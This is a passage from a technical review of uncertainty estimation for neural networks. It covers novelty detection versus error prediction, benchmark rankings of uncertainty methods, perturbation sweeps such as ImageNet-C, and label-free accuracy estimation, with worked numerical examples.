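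$$R(x) + \frac{\alpha\, t}{1-\alpha}\, g(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is the risk under the familiar distribution. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a similar rule from the top class probability and the density ratio, with selective prediction and novelty detection as special cases.

Density ratios can be very large, so even a small $\alpha$ can change the decision. With the three images and $t = 0.9$, the model rejects the blurred animal first if $\alpha$ is below about 0.008 and the photograph from the new camera first if $\alpha$ is larger; it doesn't reject the rare breed first at any value of $\alpha$.

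Franc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably learn this best rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. A learner that has only familiar data will choose the same selector whatever the unfamiliar inputs are, and that selector will do badly if they fall where it accepts inputs. Their method therefore adds an unlabelled sample of inputs from actual use, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar ones. Developers can often collect such a sample, but only once the system is running.

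A common shortcut avoids the density ratio by checking novelty first and classifying only the inputs that pass. Bomatter and Gouk's two-stage filter for brain recordings also applies novelty and confidence in separate stages. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) call the shortcut reject-or-classify and object that novelty and uncertainty about the class never affect each other, so the rule rejects an image just over the novelty threshold however easy it is to classify. They add that the rule rejects with complete certainty and doesn't correct a novelty score that rises too slowly or too quickly.

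Their alternative treats "unknown" as an extra class. They take new in-distribution images, relabel the 5% with the highest novelty scores as "unknown", and fit a curve that converts the novelty score into a logit for that class. A softmax over all the logits then gives one set of probabilities. Suppose two images have the same novelty score, which gives each a logit of 3 for "unknown". If the first image's logits for cat and dog are 5 and 1, the model answers "cat" with a probability of 0.87. If the second image's are 2 and 1, "unknown" gets 0.67 and the model abstains.

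Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested this on ImageNet. They counted an abstention as correct on images from new classes and as an error on all other images. With maximum logit as the novelty score, the error rate fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points on all five collections of new-class images. It rose slightly elsewhere, from 67.7% to 68.2% on corrupted images and from 79.8% to 80.2% on artistic ones. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved in most tests.

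The choice of novelty score mattered much more than how it was combined with confidence. Under reject-or-classify, switching from maximum logit to Mahalanobis distance lowered the error on photographs of unfamiliar plants from 51.8% to 16.5%, but raised it on ordinary ImageNet test images from 25.2% to 34.1%. Which score is better depends on how often new classes appear and how serious errors on them are. Whoever sets up the method makes part of that decision in advance by choosing the 5%.

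### How the rankings change with the task

Even if the best scores differ in theory, the same methods could still perform best on every test in practice. Paplhám and colleagues first checked how much the best scores themselves disagree, using a regression problem in which they knew every quantity exactly. Each score selected 20% of the inputs. For selective prediction and the regret task, 26% of the inputs selected by either score were selected by both. This overlap was at most 1% between selective prediction and each of the other tasks. They had built the problem with separate regions of noise, sparse data and rapid oscillation, so it illustrates how large the disagreement can be, but not its typical size.

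They then compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on real images, measuring excess risk against people's votes on each image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The DCIC collection covers subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL has several people's guesses at the age of each face. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the methods' rankings on two tasks. Unfamiliar images are "near" if they resemble the familiar ones and "far" otherwise. The DCIC column is the median over the five datasets on which the regret ranking was stable.

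| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret task and near-OOD detection | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Regret task and far-OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret task and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Far-OOD detection and active learning | 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
| Regret task and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret task, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

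With only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not significantly different from zero, so the low values are imprecise and some could hide a moderate agreement. The individual reversals are clearer evidence. These are the ranks of four methods on CIFAR-10H, where 1 is best and 14 is worst:

| Method | Near-OOD detection | Active learning | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
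| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 9 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 13 |

DDU scores an image by how common its features are in the training data. In active learning it did worse than choosing images at random, with an average accuracy of 67.3% against 77.6%. Across the eight DCIC datasets it had the highest average AUROC for novelty, 0.921, but came fourteenth of fifteen methods on the regret task, hardly better than a random ordering.

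The evidential network, which outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, ranked first under log loss but thirteenth under Brier loss, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The loss is part of the decision, so it must be specified along with the task. Suppose people call an image a cat 90% of the time and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. The excess risk is 0.29 under log loss and 0.245 under Brier loss, but zero if only the chosen label counts, because the model still picks "cat", as most people do.

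The benchmark measures how well a method orders its own predictions, so that methods with different accuracies can be compared. For a user who wants little avoidable error, excess risk is more useful. The evidential network ordered its predictions best under log loss but had the most excess risk, averaging 0.81 over all levels of coverage. SWAG, which averages networks saved at different points in training, had only 0.11.

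### Where the distinction makes little difference

Selective prediction and the regret task ranked the methods almost identically, although the two tasks conflict sharply on the three invented images. Most of the networks' risk on CIFAR-10H was excess risk, and ranking the images by risk and by excess risk gave orderings with a correlation of 0.99. The weight $w$ has little effect when one score orders the inputs correctly for both tasks.

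The tasks differ more when a model is close to the best possible predictor. When Paplhám and colleagues trained the networks for one tree dataset on the full distribution of votes instead of a single label, only 23% of the remaining risk was excess, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25. The distinction may therefore matter more as models improve, at least on problems with real ambiguity.

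Even then, current methods gain little from the theorem. Paplhám and colleagues used the test data to choose the best weighted sum of each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates, then measured the remaining gap to the best possible trade-offs on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (random). On the two stable datasets where risk and excess risk clearly differed, the weighted sum reduced the gap by a median of only 4% and 9% compared with the best single estimate, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. The formula is right for the true quantities, but the estimates do not separate them well enough for it to help much.

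In active learning, by contrast, even perfect knowledge of the excess risk did not help much. Paplhám and colleagues let a learner choose images by its true excess risk, calculated from the votes. On the DCIC datasets, ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, led to higher average accuracy than the true excess risk in 79 of 81 comparisons. With networks trained on a single label per image, choosing by true excess risk did worse than random choice in every run on six of seven datasets. On the faces, it beat random choice for all fourteen methods, but for ten of them the method's own uncertainty estimates did better. This is strong evidence against using active learning to judge whether a method estimates excess risk well.

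Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, had reached a similar conclusion by varying the uncertainty measure while keeping the model fixed. For selective prediction, they prove that ranking predictions by expected loss is optimal, and in their experiments total uncertainty worked best when they computed it with the same loss they used to judge the predictions. For detecting novel inputs, mutual information did best. When an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on unfamiliar images of house numbers, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.868 for the Brier version of epistemic uncertainty and 0.776 for the version based only on the chosen label.

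That last version did best in active learning, on handwritten digits and small medical images. It ignores disagreements that don't affect the answer. If one ensemble member predicts 90/10 and another 60/40, both choose the same class and the measure is zero, while the mutual information is about 0.06. Hofman and colleagues argue that labelling such an image teaches the model little. The benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues supports this only mildly. On CIFAR-10, the two measures differed for nine methods. The measure based on the chosen label led to higher accuracy for seven of them, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points.

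Hofman and colleagues also caution that the ranking of scores in their novelty result depends on the kind of shift tested, so mutual information might not be the best score for blurred images or adversarial attacks. "Novelty detection" is therefore still too vague to define a task, which is consistent with the density ratio's dependence on $p_{\text{ood}}$.

### Whether votes can replace the true label distribution

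The regret benchmark is only as reliable as the votes it uses as a reference. Paplhám and colleagues describe the votes as a benchmark reference because nobody knows the true distribution of labels for a photograph.

Sampling error is a minor problem on CIFAR-10H. Even if a two-class model predicted the true probabilities perfectly, the votes of 50 people would differ slightly from them, giving the model an apparent excess risk of about 0.01 under log loss, or about 0.05 with 10 voters. By comparison, one of the CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark had an average excess risk of 0.34. Sampling error matters more for the easy images, whose excess risk may be so small that their order is partly chance.

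A bigger problem is that the share of votes for an answer may not match how often that answer is right. If a blurred shape is a cat 70% of the time, and all 50 annotators judge a cat more likely, they will all vote "cat" and the votes will show no uncertainty. Careless annotators can make the votes show too much uncertainty. If 45 of 50 people say "cat", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, and the animal is a cat, the model's loss on the true label is only 0.01. Measured against the votes, its excess risk is 0.14, because it is more certain than the annotators.

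This objection has little force for APPA-REAL, because the task is to predict how old a person looks, so people's guesses are the target. Votes are also a reasonable reference wherever a system is supposed to reproduce human judgement. They are weakest where the annotators could all miss a fact, such as a disease that doesn't show clearly on a scan. Generated outcomes like those of Wizgall and colleagues avoid this problem, but they are artificial.

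The training labels also complicate the comparison, because the CIFAR-10 networks learned from one label per image but were compared with a distribution of votes. Part of their excess risk therefore comes from failing to reproduce disagreement that was absent from their training labels. On the stable DCIC datasets, training on the votes lowered the median excess share of the risk from 59% to 37%. These complications make the exact order of methods on the regret task less certain, but they don't undermine the finding that different methods do best at novelty detection and active learning, because neither test needs votes to score a method.

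### Who names the decision

Paplhám and colleagues' position resolves part of the dispute, because the difference between $R(x)$ and $g(x)$ explains why both sides are right. Guérin and colleagues are right that a perfect novelty detector is a poor error detector, and Li and colleagues are right that a classifier's uncertainty is a poor measure of novelty. A high AUROC on unfamiliar images also does not prove that a method measures epistemic uncertainty in general, although many papers have treated it as proof.

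But Guérin and colleagues also claim that the purpose of a safety monitor is to reject wrong predictions. No theorem about optimal scores can confirm or refute this, because it is a claim about which task the monitor has. Whoever specifies the system has to decide, and can often base the decision on what will happen after a warning. Total risk is the right target if the machine stops, while excess risk is closer to the right target if a better predictor takes over. An engineer who wants to know whether a camera has changed needs the density ratio, even if every prediction is still correct.

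The choice is harder when a single alarm has to serve several people. An operator may want to avoid stopping a working system, while a regulator wants to know when it leaves the conditions under which it was tested. Separate monitors, as in EASA's guidance, let each use a suitable score. With a single alarm, someone has to decide how much an unfamiliar input matters relative to an error. In the example, changing $\alpha$ from 0.007 to 0.009 reversed the conclusion, and few developers could justify a weight that precisely.

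Knowing the decision also doesn't give developers the quantities they need to compute the best score. The density ratio depends on inputs nobody has seen yet, and the excess risk depends on outcomes nobody can fully observe. Developers have to use estimates, and information about one quantity may improve the estimate of another, as when Lahlou and colleagues used density to predict errors. Developers who have chosen the right target therefore still have to test whether the available score tracks it under the shifts that matter.

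## How to test a score with perturbations of increasing strength

Mildly altered inputs keep their original labels, so one can test, without labeling new data, whether a score rises as stronger perturbations reduce a model's performance.

### The procedure

A sweep has five steps:

1. Choose several kinds of perturbation, such as noise, blur and brightness.
2. Set increasing strengths for each kind, with the unaltered inputs as the starting point.
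3. Apply every kind and strength to the same labelled test inputs.
4. Run the model and the score on every altered copy, and record the error and the score for each input.
5. Compare the two, both from one strength to the next and among inputs at the same strength.

Using the same inputs at every strength ensures that only the perturbation changes. If the blurred images came from a different collection, accuracy might drop only because their subjects were harder. Bomatter and Gouk paired their altered brain recordings with the originals for this reason.

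Graded tests of this kind became standard with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller version. Hendrycks and Dietterich were studying how well classifiers classify images with corruptions absent from their training data, so they measured accuracy but no warning score.

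Some later work measures only the score. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports how well a network's uncertainty separates corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The area under the precision–recall curve rises from 58.8 at the lowest severity to 79.7 at the highest, so stronger corruption is easier to detect. This is a test of novelty detection, because the measure doesn't include the network's accuracy.

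### Alignment with performance as a criterion

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) explicitly required uncertainty estimates to track performance. They studied methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single run of one network, and tested whether the estimates correlate with the network's performance as a distribution shift grows. They call this property calibration, although it concerns only the order of the estimates.

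Their measure starts by sorting $N$ predictions from least to most uncertain. Let $F(q_i)$ be the accuracy among the first $i$ predictions, where $q_i = i/N$, and let $F_R(q_i)$ be the accuracy expected from a random order, which is simply the overall accuracy. The area under the lift curve is

$$\text{AULC} = -1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{F(q_i)}{F_R(q_i)}, \qquad \text{rAULC} = \frac{\text{AULC}}{\text{AULC of a perfect order}}.$$

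A random order gives an rAULC of 0 on average, a perfect order gives 1, and a score that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones gives a negative rAULC. For example, if four predictions in order of increasing uncertainty are right, right, wrong and right, the running accuracies are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. Dividing these by the overall accuracy of 3/4, averaging the results and subtracting 1 gives an AULC of 0.139. The AULC would be 0.25 if the wrong answer came last, so the rAULC is 0.139/0.25, or 0.56.

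For regression, researchers usually correlate the score with the size of the error. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025), which studies networks that estimate a camera's position from a photograph, uses the Spearman correlation and treats +1 as the ideal.

### One score and two models

An invented example shows how a score can pass such a test and still be of little use. A novelty score and two models face the same inputs at four strengths:

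| Strength | Novelty score | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 94% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 93% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 92% | 40% |

For both models, the score and the error rise at every step, so the Spearman correlation between them is +1. Suppose the four strengths are equally common and a monitor discards every answer with a score above 0.5, which removes strengths 3 and 4. Of the discarded answers, 92.5% are correct for model A and 52.5% for model B. Discarding this half of the answers raises accuracy on the remaining answers from 71% to 90% for model B, but only from 93.5% to 94.5% for model A.

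Linear correlation between the score and the error doesn't show which model the score is more useful for. It is 0.996 for model A and 0.966 for model B, although the score is less useful for model A. Correlation doesn't measure how much the error rises, which is 3 percentage points for model A and 55 for model B. A rising curve is therefore not enough, and a sweep should also report the accuracy of the answers that a given threshold would discard.

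The example also suggests including perturbations that are visible but harmless, because these best distinguish a novelty score from a score that follows the error. The novelty score rises while the other stays low, whereas a change that is both visible and damaging raises both. Researchers can find harmless perturbations only by measuring accuracy, because a change that is harmless to model A may sharply reduce model B's accuracy.

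Bramlage and Curio (2025) ran a similar check in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*. They trained a second network to estimate the uncertainty of a first network, which predicts distances in photographs of rooms. When they added noise to the photographs at seven strengths, the average estimated uncertainty rose with the noise. They then gave the second network the noisy photographs with the first network's predictions for the clean ones. The estimated uncertainty rose almost as much as before, even though those predictions and their errors had not changed.

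Bramlage and Curio wanted to confirm that their method responds to the input, and it does. But the result is a concern for a score that should follow the error, because much of the rise would have happened without any extra error. The mismatched pair never occurs in use, so the check is better evidence of why the score rises than of how well it would perform.

### When strength drives both curves

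Stronger perturbations tend to raise both the error and almost any score that reacts to the input. If researchers pool inputs from all strengths before computing a correlation or an AUROC, this shared trend makes the score look better than it is.

Suppose model B receives 100 inputs at each strength, and each input gets the score listed in the table for its strength. Inputs at the same strength then have identical scores, so the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones is 0.5 at every strength. Pooled over the four strengths, the AUROC is 0.78 for model B and 0.55 for model A, so pooling does show the difference between the models. But the 0.78 depends on the mix of strengths, which the experimenter chose. With only strengths 1 and 4, it would be 0.81.

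A score that only measures the amount of blur can reach 0.78, which weakens Postels and colleagues' argument that a score must take the predictor into account to do well on their test. They compute their measures both ways and compare methods on the pooled values.

Computing the correlation between score and error separately at each perturbation strength ensures that differences in strength cannot explain it. *Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics* (2026) does this for a model that locates points on the body from motion-capture data. As the noise in the data increased to 30 mm, the average error grew, but the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error stayed between 0.592 and 0.597.

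Curves of average error and average uncertainty provide much weaker evidence. In *EviDep* (2026), which estimates depression severity from recordings, both generally rose as the researchers perturbed more of each recording, up to 90%. The curves show that uncertainty responds to perturbation, but not that the worst estimates received the highest uncertainty.

The same check works on a real shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) tested whether uncertainty tracked errors on patients from an unfamiliar cohort or was merely higher for all of them. The Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error was modest, at 0.318, but the 30% of records with the highest uncertainty contained about 61% of the misclassified cases.

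Researchers can also compare each perturbed image with its original. Among the images that a network classified correctly before the perturbation, they can check whether the score rose more for those it now gets wrong than for those it still gets right.

### When the label does not survive

A sweep relies on the original label staying valid, but strong perturbations can make it invalid. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. When the object is no longer visible, a model can't fairly be expected to predict the original label.

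The problem also occurs with tabular data. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) perturbs such data by shuffling the values within some columns. Each value remains plausible, but if a wine's acidity and alcohol content now come from other wines, its original quality rating may no longer be correct.

Perturbations that destroy the label inflate the correlation between score and error, because the error and most scores are close to their maximum at the top strength. The remaining error is also largely aleatoric, since the input no longer shows what the label describes. A score for total risk should then rise, but one for excess risk need not. Researchers can ask people to label a sample of the perturbed inputs and drop the strengths at which people fail too. If they have labels from several people for each input, they can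 instead keep those strengths and measure the error against the new labels.

### Comparing different kinds of perturbation

Severity 3 of fog and severity 3 of brightness have only the number in common. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object more than brightness does, and they adjust for this by dividing a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For a corruption $c$ and a network $f$ with error $E^f_{s,c}$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

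$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

A ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on images with altered brightness and 89% as many on images blurred as if by frosted glass. Measuring errors relative to AlexNet's makes error rates easier to compare across corruptions, but it doesn't put a warning score on a common scale.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, solve this by comparing shifts that lower accuracy by the same amount. They trained networks to recognise broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. For example, a network that learned "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars might be shown a ship, for which the correct answer is still "vehicle". They then corrupted images of the familiar subtypes and found the severity at which each corruption lowered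 accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. If a corruption lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points at severity 2 and 40 at severity 3, for example, they can match a 30-point drop by taking the midpoint between the two severities and reading the confidence there.

Visible corruption lowered a ResNet-50's average confidence by 17.3 percentage points, while new subtypes that looked normal lowered it by 9.9, although accuracy fell by the same amount in both cases. A score that followed the average error would have changed equally in both.

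Matching is not always possible. On photographs of plants and animals, the new subtypes reduced accuracy so little that only 3 of the 15 corruptions could be matched, since most of the others reduced it more even at their lowest severity. Some perturbations also have no order of strength. Bomatter and Gouk changed the reference electrode of their recordings in three ways, none of them clearly more severe than the others. Such variants can be included in a comparison across kinds, but a correlation with strength would be meaningless.

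A simple way to make this comparison is to plot the average score against the average error for every kind and strength of perturbation on one graph. If the score tracks the error, the points fall close to a single curve. If the points for blur lie well above those for noise at the same error, the score is too sensitive to blur, and a threshold chosen on one kind will fail on the other.

Researchers can test for that failure by choosing the threshold on some kinds of perturbation and applying it to others. When Kalita and Singh did this with an alarm for shift, balanced accuracy was 0.94 for softmax confidence and 0.91 for the margin, but 0.72 for their consistency score.

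### Scores that run out of range

Many scores are bounded. With ten classes, the top softmax probability cannot fall below 0.1, and the AUROC for detecting a perturbation cannot exceed 1. Once every brightened photograph scores higher than every ordinary one, further brightening cannot raise the AUROC, even if the network's accuracy drops from 55% to 38%.

Other scores hardly change even when performance falls sharply. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on increasingly abstract pictures, including tattoos. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell by about 76% on the tattoos, and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETRx lost about 69% of its average precision, but its entropy changed only slightly. A rank correlation can hide this difference because it ignores how much a score rises.

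One remedy is to report the score's rise relative to its spread on unaltered inputs. A rise of 0.003 is useful if those scores vary by 0.001 but useless if they vary by 0.1. Researchers can also test more perturbation strengths where accuracy falls fastest, and replace a bounded score with an unbounded one such as energy.

Mikriukov and colleagues use a related check, the standard deviation of the uncertainty divided by its mean. A low value means the model is about equally uncertain on all inputs, so the score can't separate them. The score varies more when the value is high, but that variation may be unrelated to the model's errors.

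### Synthetic perturbations and real shifts

Su and colleagues' results also show how tests with artificial corruption can mislead. In a sweep over blur and noise, confidence would look fairly responsive to falling accuracy, but the same networks remained confident on new subtypes, where accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points or more on three of the four large datasets.

Results can also depend on image size. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which presents an early version of ImageNet-C, found that robustness on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. CIFAR-10-C is popular and takes little compute, but its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so results on it may not hold for larger images.

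A driving simulator allows more realistic sweeps and supplies the correct label for every pixel. Postels and colleagues used one to lower the sun from midday to just below the horizon and to increase the rain in four steps. DDU, the feature-density score, had an AUROC of 0.731 for finding errors on artificially corrupted street photographs but only 0.467 in the simulator, slightly worse than chance.

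Bomatter and Gouk describe their perturbations as a controlled testbed rather than a full model of reality, and it is sensible to treat any sweep this way. A score that fails on simple blur is unlikely to be reliable in use, but one that passes still needs testing on real shifted data. The kinds of perturbation should also resemble faults the system could meet, such as a wrong sampling rate in a hospital recording.

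### The average error of a batch and the order within it

An operator can use a score to decide when conditions are too poor to keep the model in use, provided the score's average tracks the model's average error. Using a score to reject the riskiest inputs and keep the rest requires it to rank individual inputs by risk. In the invented example, the score that depends only on perturbation strength is perfect for the first purpose, at least for model B, but useless for the second whenever all inputs are perturbed at the same strength.

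*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) shows that a score can rank a network's errors about equally well under a mild and a strong shift, even though the network performs far worse under the strong one. The network marks out regions of an image, and the Dice score measures how well those regions overlap with the correct ones. Mild noise and blur lowered the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.517, and a strong shift lowered it to 0.186. The AUROC for ranking wrong pixels above right ones fell from 0.765 to 0.648 under the mild shift and was 0.655 under the strong one. The ranking was of little help under the strong shift, because most pixels were wrong and few would remain after the wrong ones were discarded.

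A sweep should therefore report both properties. For a model that approximates scientific simulations, *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025) compares uncertainty with error both at individual points in space and for whole simulations. Faults in the two properties also need different repairs. If confidence is too high by a similar amount everywhere, rescaling can correct the average. Su and colleagues point out that rescaling doesn't repair a poor ordering. On unseen subtypes, the AUROC for detecting errors fell by 0.15 to 0.18 in most of their datasets.

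### Estimating a batch's accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a batch's accuracy from the scores of its individual inputs. The simplest is to average the model's confidence over the batch. This average is the right estimate if the model is calibrated in the usual sense, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

This condition often fails under shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found that rescaling confidence using familiar data worked well for small shifts, but methods that account for epistemic uncertainty did much better as the shift grew. On Su and colleagues' largest dataset, a ResNet-50 averaged 82.3% confidence on new subtypes but was 60.7% accurate.

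A correction called difference of confidences estimates accuracy by subtracting the drop in average confidence from the accuracy on familiar data. The same ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 91.0% on familiar subtypes, and its average confidence fell from 93.4% on those subtypes to 82.3%, so the estimate is 91.0 − (93.4 − 82.3) = 79.9%. That is still 19 percentage points too high, because confidence fell much less than accuracy.

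Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy on new inputs as the share of them with confidence above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold so that the share of familiar validation inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on them. For example, if the model is 90% accurate on the validation inputs and 90% of them have confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 75% of the inputs in a new batch have confidence above 0.7, the estimated accuracy on that batch is 75%.

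Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Generalization Error Prediction Scoring Functions*, applied this kind of threshold to confidence, stability and agreement scores. Stability is the share of randomly altered copies of an image that get the same prediction, and agreement is the share of independently trained networks that give the same answer as the monitored one. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C and on STL10, which contains images of similar objects from another source. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

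| Score | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.5 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 14.9 |
| Stability | 9.4 | 17.0 | 27.4 | 34.4 |
| Agreement | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

All three estimates got worse as the corruption increased, which is when an operator would most need them. Confidence did tolerably on corruption but poorly on STL10, another sign that synthetic results may not carry over. Agreement was the best of the three throughout. The test used ten networks to measure it, but the benefit levelled off at about four.

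Agreement between networks does not reveal a mistake they all share. Trivedi and colleagues paired each CIFAR-10 class with a particular handwritten digit, so that a network could classify the images from the digit alone. When they shuffled the digits at test time, the estimates from all three scores were wrong by 79 to 87 percentage points, because the networks had all learned the same shortcut.

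In 2025, Deng, Tu and colleagues, in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve estimates and found that those which also consider the spread of predictions over the classes did best. A network in trouble often assigns most images to a few classes, and average confidence cannot show this. Their strongest estimate arranges the predicted probabilities in a matrix $P$, with one row for each of $n$ images and one column for each of $k$ classes, and computes

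$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\, n}}.$$

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is large when the rows are confident and varied. With two classes and many images, the ratio is 1 if the network assigns probability 1 to a single class for each image and splits the images evenly between cat and dog. It is 0.71 if the network assigns probability 1 to cat for every image, and 0.5 if it assigns probability 0.5 to each class every time. Average confidence would be 1 in the first two cases.

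Deng and colleagues measured how well a straight line fits the relationship between each estimate and the true accuracy across many test sets. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains, averaged over several networks.

| Test sets | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.992 |
| Bird species | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.989 |
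| ImageNet-C | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, 3D corruptions | 0.956 | 0.985 | 0.975 |

The averages hide some failures. For a ConvNeXt network on ImageNet-C, the $R^2$ was 0.543 for average confidence and 0.409 for ATC, but 0.967 for the nuclear norm. On the 3D corruptions, which account for scene depth, ATC was slightly better. With the nuclear norm, real shifted datasets also fell close to the line fitted on synthetic corruptions, while with ATC, sketches and photographs of objects in unusual settings deviated from it.

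Even when $R^2$ is high, a developer needs labelled test sets to fit the line that converts the nuclear norm into an accuracy. Synthetic corruptions can provide these sets. The method also assumes that the classes are about equally common. In the example above, a perfect classifier that receives only cats gets 0.71, the same as a broken one that calls everything a cat. In tests with uneven classes, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one, while average confidence continued to track accuracy. All of these results assume that no new classes appear.

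Labelling a small random sample requires none of these assumptions, and on STL10, 100 labels would give about as accurate an estimate as the ten networks did. The labels also make it possible to check whether the score still ranks wrong answers above right ones, which can't be determined from an average over an unlabelled batch. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* recommends tracking the average uncertainty on all inputs to a deployed system and checking the ranking on a small labelled subset.

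## What perturbation tests show on images, sensor data and regression

Two early studies found that uncertainty estimates become less reliable as inputs move away from the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several methods on images corrupted at five severities. Calibration got worse with severity for every method, although ensembles held up best, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee it on corrupted ones. *Deeply Uncertain* (Caldeira and Nord, 2020) trained networks on simulated measurements of a pendulum. When the test measurements lay far from the training data, none of the three methods tested gave uncertainties large enough to match the errors.

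In later sweeps, uncertainty sometimes rises with the error, sometimes rises much faster, and sometimes stays low while the error grows. Some sweeps measure only how well a score detects the perturbation, so they don't show whether the score tracks the error.

### Uncertainty that rises with the error

In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) tested a network whose units switch at random between two activation functions, the functions that turn a unit's input into its output. They ran the network five times on each image, averaged the predictions and used the variance as the uncertainty. They compared this method with others on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise at severities 1, 3 and 5.

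Their main measure is the expected calibration error. It is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. The table gives accuracy first and calibration error second. The figures for clean images come from their main experiment.

| Noise severity | Deep ensemble | MC-Dropout | Random activations |
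|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9%, 0.009 | 93.5%, 0.011 | 94.6%, 0.009 |
| 1 | 85.0%, 0.042 | 83.0%, 0.015 | 84.0%, 0.040 |
| 3 | 43.0%, 0.276 | 43.9%, 0.184 | 43.1%, 0.202 |
| 5 | 15.9%, 0.266 | 17.2%, 0.263 | 17.0%, 0.162 |

Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so these figures put the ensemble's average confidence at 94.0% or more on clean images and 42.5% or less at severity 5. It therefore fell by at least 51 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 79. The ensemble's uncertainty clearly rose with its error, though probably not by enough to match it.

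The shortfall matters to anyone who uses the probabilities directly. A network that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have a log loss of 2.30. The three methods in the table did slightly better at severity 3, with losses between 1.89 and 2.21, but worse at severity 5, with losses between 2.98 and 4.01.

The results for two other methods in the same test look unreliable. Averaging predictions over altered copies of each image had 29.2% accuracy at severity 1, and a Laplace approximation, which estimates the uncertainty in a trained network's weights, had 28.3%. Both methods start from an ordinary trained network, and an ensemble of five such networks scored 85.0%. Averaging five networks doesn't normally add more than 50 percentage points, so the set-ups probably differed in some other way. The test also covers only one kind of noise, and calibration error doesn't measure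 whether wrong answers had lower confidence than right ones at the same severity.

Bramlage and Curio use one network to estimate the uncertainty of a separate depth-estimation network. On ordinary test photographs, its estimates ranked errors better than those of an ensemble of five depth networks, with a Spearman correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error of 0.53 compared with 0.40. They also tested seven levels of noise, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For this test, they graph the uncertainty estimates against the depth network's actual error but don't give a correlation coefficient.

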